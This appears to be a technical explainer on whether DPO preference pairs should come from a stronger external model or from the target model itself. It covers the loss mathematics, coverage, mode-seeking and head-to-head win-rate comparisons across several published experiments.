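# Preference data from a stronger model or from the model itself: which trains a language model better?

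## What is a preference pair, and which parts of it can come from outside?

A preference pair is a piece of training data that consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response is better. After pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to continue text, developers use preference pairs to make the model's answers more helpful, accurate or safe. The model being trained is called the target model. Developers can have it write both responses, or take one or both from people or other models. They decide separately who or what ranks the responses.

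Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread rise?" One response explains that yeast turns sugar in the dough into carbon dioxide and that the gluten traps the gas. The other says that bread rises because flour swells in the oven's heat. A judge, either a person or a program, marks the first response as chosen and the second as rejected. Training then makes the first response more probable relative to the second. Training on tens of thousands of such pairs also changes the target model's answers to prompts outside the dataset.

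### From the pair to the training signal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first, and it has no use for the rejected response. The target learns to imitate given responses by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response to imitate, $\theta$ the target's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the target writes $y$ when given $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset. In the bread example, SFT would train the target on the yeast answer and discard the oven answer.

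Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses both. Its first step is to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. The Bradley-Terry rule, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to rankings:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that the judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$. On the right, $r(x,y)$ is the score of a response, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a probability. Two equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing. Developers fit the reward model by making the recorded rankings as probable as they can under this rule:

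$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\phi$ the parameters of the reward model. In the second step the target writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those with high scores. A penalty keeps the target close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the target from before this training.

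Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the mathematical solution of the RLHF problem and rearranged it. The reward of a response then equals a constant, beta, times the logarithm of the ratio between the target's and the reference model's probability for it, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and what remains is a loss on the target itself:

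$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $g(y)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of response $y$ above its value under that model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the target close to the reference. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the implicit reward margin, which is $\beta$ times the difference between $g$ for the chosen response and $g$ for the rejected one.

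At the start of training, the target and reference models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose beta is 0.1, and the log-probability of the yeast answer rises by 2 while that of the oven answer falls by 3. The margin is then 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. Both would be the same if the log-probability of the yeast answer fell by 5 and that of the oven answer by 10. DPO rewards a relative change, so a low loss does not mean that the target has become likely to write the chosen response. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that in trained models the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

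Updates also get smaller as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues showed that every pair pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with a weight that falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to below 0.01 at a margin of five, so a pair that the target already separates widely adds almost nothing.

### Three choices behind "external data"

The DPO loss contains no term for who wrote the two responses or who ranked them. Developers choose both when they build the dataset, and "external data" can refer to either the responses or the ranking.

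In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference model and have people rank them. They note that in practice people would rather reuse a public dataset, whose responses another model may have written. In that case, they recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between it and the unknown model that wrote them.

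An own response is one that the target wrote; an external response comes from a person or another model. The judge can vary independently of the writer, so a fair test of writers has to use the same judge for all of them. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the experimenters sampled two own responses for each prompt and had PairRM, a small ranking model, choose between them. GPT-4 had ranked the external pairs, so they ranked those again with PairRM. Otherwise, any difference in the result could have come from the change of judge. Meng and colleagues report that using a stronger reward model instead of PairRM to rank the target's own responses gave significantly better models.

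The third choice is when to sample the responses. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call data on-policy if the current target has just produced it, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, including people, a stronger teacher and earlier versions of the target. The target's own responses can therefore be off-policy. If developers sample a dataset once and then run DPO on it, the responses match the target at the first step but match it less and less as training continues. Meng and colleagues sampled in a single pass, so they describe their set-up only as closer to on-policy. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish on-policy and off-policy data from online and offline training, which differ in whether the dataset grows or stays fixed during training.

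### Common designs

Many DPO experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public sources and assembled a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 and Bard down to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. Four models drawn at random from the pool answered each prompt. GPT-4 then read the four answers side by side, wrote a rationale and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues included models of different sizes from each family so that the same writing style would appear at several levels of quality.

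The binarized version of UltraFeedback, which most DPO experiments use, turns the four scored answers into a pair by taking the one with the highest overall score as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. The two responses almost always come from different models, and the target model need not be one of them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still takes its prompts from UltraFeedback and uses the original pairs as a baseline.

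The responses that humans rank may be written by models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chose between two model responses, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used two different models from a pool of 17 to answer each prompt and collected three to five independent human judgements on each of 40,476 samples. They kept the three judgements that agreed best and dropped samples on which even those three differed widely. When a new model is trained on such a dataset, both responses in each pair come from outside that model.

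Some designs use no judge and label each answer by which model wrote it. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired answers by GPT-4o, always marked as chosen, with the target model's own answers, always marked as rejected. This assumes that the stronger model always wrote the better answer. Both answers can also come from outside under such a rule, as in the DPO data for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs in that data contain one answer by Qwen3-32B and one by Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller.

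| Design | Writer of the chosen response | Writer of the rejected response | Judge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pair, reward model | Target | Target | Reward model | Meng and colleagues; "Self+RM" in Wang, Chen and colleagues |
| Cross-source pair | GPT-4o or another stronger model | Target | None: the source decides | "GPT-4o+Self" in Wang, Chen and colleagues |
| Pool of many models | Any of 17 models | Any of 17 models | GPT-4 | Cui and colleagues |
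| Human-ranked pair | One of two models | The other model | People | HelpSteer3-Preference |
| Own pair, self-ranked | Target | Target | Target | Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* |
| Strong against weak | Larger external model | Smaller external model | None: size decides | Part of Olmo 3's DPO data |

Some variants fall between the table's rows. Wang, Chen and colleagues also let a reward model pick the best and worst answers from a pool generated by six or eleven models, including the target. In another variant, they keep the original dataset's chosen response and have the target write the rejected one. They label this "human-chosen", which is imprecise for prompts from UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 chose those responses.

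Most controlled comparisons of these designs use DPO to train models with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The self-ranked example in the table uses a 70-billion-parameter model.

### How much of "self-generated" data is the model's own

In the usual own-response design, the target model writes the responses and something else ranks them. Meng and colleagues sampled five responses from the target for each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with the reward model PairRM, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. A reward model is itself trained on data that people or a stronger model ranked. Cui and colleagues, for example, trained UltraRM on GPT-4's scores and public datasets of human preferences. If a developer uses UltraRM to rank the target's responses, GPT-4's judgement still influences the target, even though GPT-4 wrote none of the responses.

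Yuan and colleagues went furthest towards removing the outside judge. The model they trained, Llama 2 70B, wrote four responses to each prompt and then scored each one from 0 to 5, following a written grading scheme. The researchers averaged three scores for each response, paired the best response with the worst and discarded ties. Training with DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced a second model, which wrote and graded the responses for 6,942 new pairs used to train a third.

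Even this procedure relied on outside help. Training began with 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 grading examples, which Yuan and colleagues kept only if the scores agreed with human rankings. A different model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts, and the team used Claude 2's comparisons of successive checkpoints to decide when to stop training. No external judge scored the pairs, but the target learned to judge from examples checked against human rankings.

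### Two measures of the result

Experiments on helpfulness mostly report the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts that represent ordinary user requests. The trained target and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers, giving the probability that the target's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, and 50% means the target is on par with the baseline.

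The raw win rate favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to be as detailed or as concise as possible and compared the results with its standard answers. The win rate was 64.3% for the detailed answers and 22.9% for the concise ones. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. With this correction, win rates in the same test ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

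The correction removes the effect of length but not the judge's other biases. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point to evidence that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models that have learned to answer like it. A target model that has imitated GPT-4 may therefore win some comparisons because its answers resemble GPT-4's.

The attack success rate measures safety as the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues took 100 prompts from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). An attack counts as successful only if the answer scores 5. With 100 prompts, each answer accounts for one percentage point, and the sampling error near 50% is about five points, so small gaps between two training sets mean little. The measure also doesn't penalize refusing harmless requests, so a target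 model that refused every request would score 0%, the best possible result.

### DPO beside reinforcement learning in 2026

DPO is no longer the obvious last step of training. Reinforcement learning uses samples from the current version of the model being trained, and it needs neither a judge nor a rejected response when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that finishes training with this kind of reinforcement learning, starting directly from SFT checkpoints, because every prompt in its reinforcement-learning data has an automatic check. Much of what users ask for can't be checked automatically. Wang, Zeng and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, where creativity and pace are matters of preference.

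Other developers keep DPO as a middle stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their reasoning models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable and open-ended tasks, and reported gains at each stage. In *Thomson* (2026), the developers ran DPO before reinforcement learning because off-policy pairs could teach the model its identity and output formats with fewer resources.

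## What does DPO learn when the two responses come from different writers?

DPO raises the probability of whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. If the target model wrote both and a judge ranked them, they differ mostly in what the judge preferred. If a stronger model wrote every chosen response and the target model wrote every rejected one, they also differ in the two writers' habits, such as length, layout, tone and common phrases. The gradient of the loss explains why the target model can learn mostly these habits.

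### How much each pair contributes

For a single pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. The bracket gives the direction of the update, and $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight that shrinks as the margin grows. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, whoever wrote the responses, and is down to 0.0067 at a margin of 5, where the loss is also about 0.007.

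Small changes spread over a whole response are enough to produce a margin of 5. With beta at 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen response must rise by 50 relative to that of the rejected one. If each response has 200 tokens (word pieces), this happens when every token of the chosen response becomes 13% more probable and every token of the rejected response 12% less. Changing the style shifts the probability of nearly every token, while correcting a wrong date affects only a few.

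If every chosen response has headed sections and no rejected response does, making headed sections more probable increases the margin of every pair, including pairs that training has not reached yet. When the margins reach 5, each update is about 75 times weaker than at the start, including the part that concerns accuracy. The target learns something about accuracy in the early steps, while each pair's weight is still near 0.5. But a feature that all chosen responses share ends the learning early, and by then the target may have learned to add headings while still making the same mistakes.

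### The first step is imitation

When the rejected responses are the target's own, their half of the gradient has a special property. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the target itself is zero. At the first step of training on cross-source pairs, the rejected responses are exactly such a sample and all the weights are equal. Their contributions therefore cancel on average, leaving

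$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

In expectation, DPO's first step follows the SFT gradient on the external responses, multiplied by $\beta/2$. In a finite dataset, the rejected responses add some noise. When the target model writes both responses and a judge ranks them, the rejected ones are no longer a random sample of its writing, so the first step follows the difference between the preferred and rejected responses.

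After the first step, the target moves away from the model that wrote the rejected responses, and the cancellation becomes inexact. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed a design that restores the cancellation in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. The chosen responses stay fixed while the current target keeps writing new rejected ones. They showed that for small beta, the gradient remains close to that of SFT on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They then compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that started with a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%. On UltraFeedback prompts, DPO with fresh rejected responses raised the win rate to 37.6%. SFT on the same chosen responses raised it to 35.8%, over nine-tenths of DPO's gain, without using any rejected responses.

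### Where training would end

Pan and colleagues also worked out which distribution minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the chosen response to prompt $x$ is $y$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the probability that the rejected response is $y$. The optimum is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

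The sign $\propto$ means that the right side still needs dividing by its total, so that the probabilities sum to one.

The ratio comes from comparing two responses, $y$ and $y'$. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, $y$ is chosen and $y'$ rejected with frequency $\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')$, and the reverse happens with frequency $\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)$. Under the logistic rule, the best-fitting margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the first frequency to the second, which equals $\log[\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)] - \log[\pi_w(y')/\pi_l(y')]$. The margin is also $\beta[g(y) - g(y')]$, where $g$ is the change in log-probability since the start of training. So $\beta\,g(y)$ must equal $\log[\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)]$ plus a constant, which gives the formula.

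The result needs two assumptions. The first is that the two responses are independent given the prompt. Cross-source pairs without a judge meet this condition, since each writer answers without regard to the other. Ranked own pairs meet it only roughly, because a response's chance of being the best of five depends on the other four. The second is that the optimum is unrestricted, so the target can give any probability to any response. A real network can't do that, and real training stops after a few passes through the data. The formula therefore gives the direction in which a dataset moves the target but is of little use for predicting where a particular run will finish. The formula does not require the labels to follow the Bradley-Terry rule.

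Reinforcement learning with the reward $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ and a penalty of strength beta for moving away from the reference model would reach the same optimum. For cross-source pairs, this reward measures how much more likely the external model is than the target to write a given response. It is zero for a response that both are equally likely to write, however good that response is.

When the rejected responses come from the reference model and beta is 1, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the optimum is $\pi_w$. DPO then imitates the chosen writer exactly, including its faults. Developers usually set beta much lower; Pan and colleagues cite values between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1 the exponent is 10, so the optimum exaggerates the differences between the writers. If the external model writes a response twice as often as the target does, that response becomes about 1,000 times more likely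 relative to one that both write equally often.

### An invented example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three types of response. Type A is careful and in the external model's style, type B is careful and in the target model's style, and type C is careless and in the target model's style. When a judge ranks pairs of the target model's own responses, it usually ranks the careful one higher. The numbers below are invented.

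| | A: external style, careful | B: own style, careful | C: own style, careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Cross-source pairs: chosen | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cross-source pairs: rejected | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Cross-source pairs: ratio | 48 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Optimum at beta = 1 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ranked own pairs: chosen | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Ranked own pairs: rejected | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
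| Ranked own pairs: ratio | 1 | 4.3 | 0.25 |
| Optimum at beta = 1 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The cross-source pairs give B and C almost the same ratio, although one is careful and the other is not. B beats C in 1.0% of these pairs and C beats B in 0.96%, so the two results nearly cancel. In the other pairs, B and C mostly lose to A, and each is the rejected response in 96% of the pairs where it appears. In the ranked own pairs, B beats C in 62% of pairs and loses to it in under 4%, a preference of about 17 to 1.

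At the two optima, the target gives careful answers 98% of the time after cross-source training and 94% of the time after training on its own pairs. The external data is therefore slightly better if the target can learn to write like the external model. If it can't, its own pairs work better. Among the answers that the target still writes in its own style, about half are careful after cross-source training, hardly more than before training, compared with 94% after training on its own pairs.

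### Responses that the data leaves out

Pairs written by the model itself also have a weakness in coverage, which is how well a dataset represents the responses that an ideal target model would give. Pan and colleagues proved that if a good response never appears in the data, a step of DPO leaves its probability unchanged.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss doesn't limit how often a model writes responses outside the dataset. The loss compares probabilities only among the responses in the dataset. Two models that agree on all those comparisons have the same loss, even if one writes a response outside the dataset 10% of the time and the other does so 90% of the time and writes only nonsense when it does.

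In the example, a developer who samples five responses per prompt from the target will see a type A response for about one prompt in ten. If the target wrote such a response only once in 10,000 attempts, the developer would see one for about one prompt in 2,000. An external model that writes them regularly can supply one for every prompt. This is the best theoretical argument for external responses, and it fits the experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which the quality of the chosen response mattered more than that of the rejected one.

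DPO can also learn from responses unlike those the target model usually writes. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) built artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on the length of the answer. When the shortest answers were best, which the reference model seldom wrote, DPO did much better than SFT on the chosen responses. When an average length was best, the two did equally well. In another version, the experimenters cut 95% of the responses to short lengths, which made the dataset quite unlike the reference model's own output. DPO again moved the target further towards short answers than SFT did. Length is an easy case, though, because a model that has learned to stop early can do so on any prompt. Careful reasoning may not transfer between prompts as easily.

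### Why a real network changes unseen responses

The proof that the probabilities of unseen responses don't change assumes that each response can be adjusted separately. In a neural network, however, all responses depend on the same parameters. Kim, Bai and colleagues trained a model for one DPO step on one pair. The chosen response became more probable, the rejected one became less probable, and unrelated responses hardly changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more probable, although it was not in the data.

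Gaps in coverage therefore matter less than the theorem suggests, because a dataset with some good responses can also raise the probability of similar ones. But the similarity may be in style rather than substance. The invented example could include a type D, which has the external model's style but is careless. D never appears in the cross-source pairs, so its ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the network generalises from A mainly by its style, training will make D more probable along with A. The target would then sound like the stronger model without being as careful. This possibility is relevant to the safety experiments of Wang, Chen and colleagues, which used answers by GPT-4o.

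Shared parameters can also make the chosen responses less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. Kim, Bai and colleagues saw this in many chosen responses when they repeated their test on a whole batch of pairs. They traced it partly to similar responses in different pairs, whose updates interfere with one another.

To find out where the lost probability goes, Tajwar and colleagues trained a model with IPO, a close relative of DPO, on a small choice problem where both responses were sampled from the reference model. With few prompts, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but with many prompts, both became less likely and the probability moved to responses outside the data, which might be better or worse.

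Tajwar and colleagues saw both patterns in language models too. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, DPO lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected responses on the AlpacaFarm preference benchmark. In Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, it raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones. They suggest that the UltraFeedback responses were easier to move apart because they came from models of different ability and differed more in meaning. Mistral's larger size may also have helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writers.

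Their mathematics supports the suggestion. When two responses share most of their wording, their gradients point in similar directions, so an update that makes the rejected response less probable also lowers the probability of the chosen one. If the gradients are on average at right angles or opposed, pushing down the rejected response leaves the chosen one more probable than it would be after the same training without the push. This advantage of pairs by different writers comes from the same distinctness that makes their margins grow quickly and their weights shrink.

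### Mode-seeking and the value of fresh samples

The advantage of fresh own samples comes partly from what Tajwar and colleagues call mode-seeking. The term refers to two ways of measuring how far the target's distribution $q$ is from an ideal distribution $p$:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence has a forward and a reverse form. SFT minimises the forward form, which is large when the target almost never writes something that the ideal model often writes. This spreads probability over all good responses. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples minimises a version of the reverse form, which is large when the target often writes something that the ideal model avoids. This removes bad responses quickly and can concentrate the target on a few good ones. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't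 minimise the reverse form exactly, but Tajwar and colleagues argue that it behaves similarly, because the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to responses that the target already favours.

In the invented example, suppose the score of each type can move freely. After one small training step on a pair with A chosen and C rejected, B receives 89% of the probability taken from C, even though B is not in the pair, because B starts at 0.48 and A at only 0.02. In the cross-source data, pairs that reject B are about as common as pairs that reject C, and training on them moves nearly all of this probability back to C. In the ranked own pairs, C is usually the rejected response, so B keeps the probability it gains.

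Sampling new responses during training keeps the data close to what the model is currently most likely to write. In their tests of reinforcement learning and related methods, Tajwar and colleagues kept the size of each update the same and varied how often the target model wrote new responses. Frequent sampling gave faster and better results when the best responses were far from the reference model's usual output, but made little difference when they were close to it. DPO on fresh samples also beat DPO on fixed data in the length tasks where the best length was unusual. Fresh samples and training against rejected responses therefore work better together than either does alone.

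Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, put a rate on this benefit. In their model, the target writes a batch of pairs, a judge ranks them, DPO updates the target, and the new target writes the next batch. Each update brings the target closer to the ideal one, so the next batch contains more of the comparisons that matter. They call this coverage improvement. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of pairs required grows as follows:

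$$n_{\text{fixed}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad n_{\text{fresh}} \lesssim \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$R$ limits how far the ideal target can be from the reference model. $C$ measures poor coverage and is large when the samples seldom vary in the ways that the ideal target's responses do. With a fixed dataset, poor coverage multiplies the amount of data needed for a given precision, but with fresh samples the two requirements no longer multiply. For $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expressions come to 100,000 for a fixed dataset and about 3,900 for fresh samples. They leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so only their growth rates are meaningful.

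The proof assumes that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry rule exactly and that a linear combination of fixed features can describe the ideal target. Language models satisfy neither condition exactly. The figure for fixed data is a worst case. Even with fresh samples, the first batch must contain on the order of $C$ pairs, so training still starts slowly if the target almost never writes a good response.

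Kim, Yun and colleagues trained two versions of Pythia-1.4B to summarise Reddit posts. One generated new pairs in each of five rounds, and the other trained five times on the pairs from the first round. The first kept improving, while the second soon stopped improving and then got worse. The team also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0%, on UltraFeedback prompts. Three passes of DPO without new samples raised the win rate to 41.3%. With new samples, it reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in successive rounds.

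Kim, Bai and colleagues got a smaller benefit when they replaced only the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, using the highest-scoring samples from the 8-billion-parameter model they were training. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs. After another round with samples from the improved model, the win rate was 58.6%, though that model had also had more training.

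The summarisation test compared a model's fresh responses with its own stale ones, so it can't show whether an external writer would have done better. The theory doesn't favour a model's own responses as such either. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that if another language model wrote the fixed dataset, $C$ has to describe that model's coverage instead, and $C$ could be small if that model is close to the ideal target. They also propose a mixture in which half of each batch comes from the current target and half from a fixed distribution computed before training. In their theoretical model, this removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds. The responses in the fixed half are chosen because comparing them reveals the most about the judge's preferences, not because they are excellent answers.

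## On general helpfulness, which source has won in direct comparisons?

Models that had already been through thorough post-training have learned at least as well from their own responses as from external ones. Weaker models that had only been through SFT have mostly learned better from external responses. These comparisons used DPO and closely related methods on models of at most 9 billion parameters, and language models judged nearly all of the results.

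*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), the first widely copied DPO recipe, used none of the trained model's own responses. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B on dialogues written by ChatGPT and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. Opinion shifted toward using the model's own responses in 2024. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues had the model write two new responses at each training step and a second language model choose between them. They reported that this beat training on a fixed dataset. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues) also reported gains from repeated rounds of training on the model's own responses, although it added answers from a stronger teacher. Meng and colleagues published preference datasets of Llama 3's and Gemma 2's own responses, which later experiments reused. These papers compared whole recipes, so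 the judge or the extra rounds may have produced some of the gains.

### One judge for both sources

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* describes a cleaner test. The external data was the binarized UltraFeedback, with 61,135 pairs from the pool of 17 models. The model's own data used the same prompts, and PairRM, with only 0.4 billion parameters, judged both sources. The experimenters trained the model with one pass of DPO, then ran a second round from the resulting model. They tried all four sequences of external and own data across the two rounds.

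The three main targets differed in their earlier training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been through SFT and RLHF. "Zephyr" was the checkpoint from before Zephyr's DPO stage, which is Mistral 7B with SFT only. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had no fine-tuning, and the team first gave it one pass of SFT. They later added Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, prepared in the same way. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

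| Target | Start | Pool | Own | Pool, then pool | Pool, then own | Own, then pool | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr (SFT only) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

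In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from the pool. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the pool as from its own responses. Phi-2 gained 0.2 points from the pool and lost 1.6 points on its own responses. With 805 test prompts, the sampling error of a win rate near 5% is up to 0.8 points, so the loss is suggestive and the gain is too small to distinguish from noise. Pythia's results need the same caution because its win rates never reached 3%.

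The second round separated Llama and Zephyr further. Llama did best with own responses twice. A second helping of the pool added only 0.1 points, while own responses after the pool added 12.8. Zephyr did best with the pool first and its own responses second. Two rounds of own responses left it at 19.2%, below the 20.8% that it reached after a single round on the pool. (The paper's running text reverses the direction of the gain ratios for Zephyr, but its results table is clear.)

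The team repeated the experiment on the three main targets with SLiC-HF, a related method with a different loss. The same sources won the first round, but by smaller margins. Llama scored 31.1% when trained with its own responses and 28.9% with the pool, while Zephyr scored 15.3% with its own responses and 17.7% with the pool. Llama trained on the pool and then on its own responses fell to 12.7%, about half its starting score, though the same order had worked well with DPO.

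To explain the pattern, the experimenters propose that preference training has two stages. During preference injection, the target hasn't yet learned the judge's preferences and seldom writes a response that would score highly, so it needs diverse pairs. During preference fine-tuning, it can already produce good responses by itself and needs high-quality pairs. On this account, Llama was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia never left the first, and Zephyr moved to the second after its round on the pool. The experimenters also propose identifying a target's stage by checking whether the judge prefers its responses to the pool's.

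### Pairs from a single stronger writer

The pool differs from a target's own responses in too many ways to show whether quality or diversity caused the difference in results. So the experimenters built a third dataset for Zephyr, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses to every prompt and PairRM ranked them. Llama's win rate was three times Zephyr's. Its responses were also better than the pool's. When GPT-4 Turbo compared a randomly picked Llama response with the pool's chosen response on 805 training prompts, Llama's length-controlled win rate was 58.8%.

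| Writer of both responses | Zephyr trained from SFT (8.1%) | Zephyr trained after a pool round (20.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two models from the pool | 20.8 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.5 | 29.3 |
| Zephyr itself | 13.7 | 33.3 |

The last two rows are the experiment's closest test of whether a stronger model's preference data beats the target's own, because they differ only in which model wrote the responses. The prompts, the judge and the construction of the pairs are the same. In the first round, the choice of writer made no difference. After a round on the pool, the target's own responses led by four points, about 1.7 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. Without the correction for length, the win rates were 37.0% for Llama's pairs and 36.9% for Zephyr's. A stronger writer therefore brought no advantage in either round, and the lead of the target's own responses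 in the second is uncertain.

DPO's loss may explain why. When Llama writes both responses in a pair, its knowledge and style appear in both and largely cancel, leaving mainly the difference that PairRM rewarded. The same is true when Zephyr writes both.

The early gain from the pool needs another explanation, since neither the strength of the writers nor the quality of the answers accounts for it. The experimenters attribute it to diversity, which they define as

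$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w^i \mid x^i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l^i \mid x^i)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the DPO loss. They recorded this gap while training Zephyr and two Qwen models. It swung widely for the pool and stayed near zero for Llama's pairs and for own pairs. "Diversity" here therefore means contrast between the two responses in a pair, as the target sees them. It doesn't measure how many topics or approaches a dataset covers.

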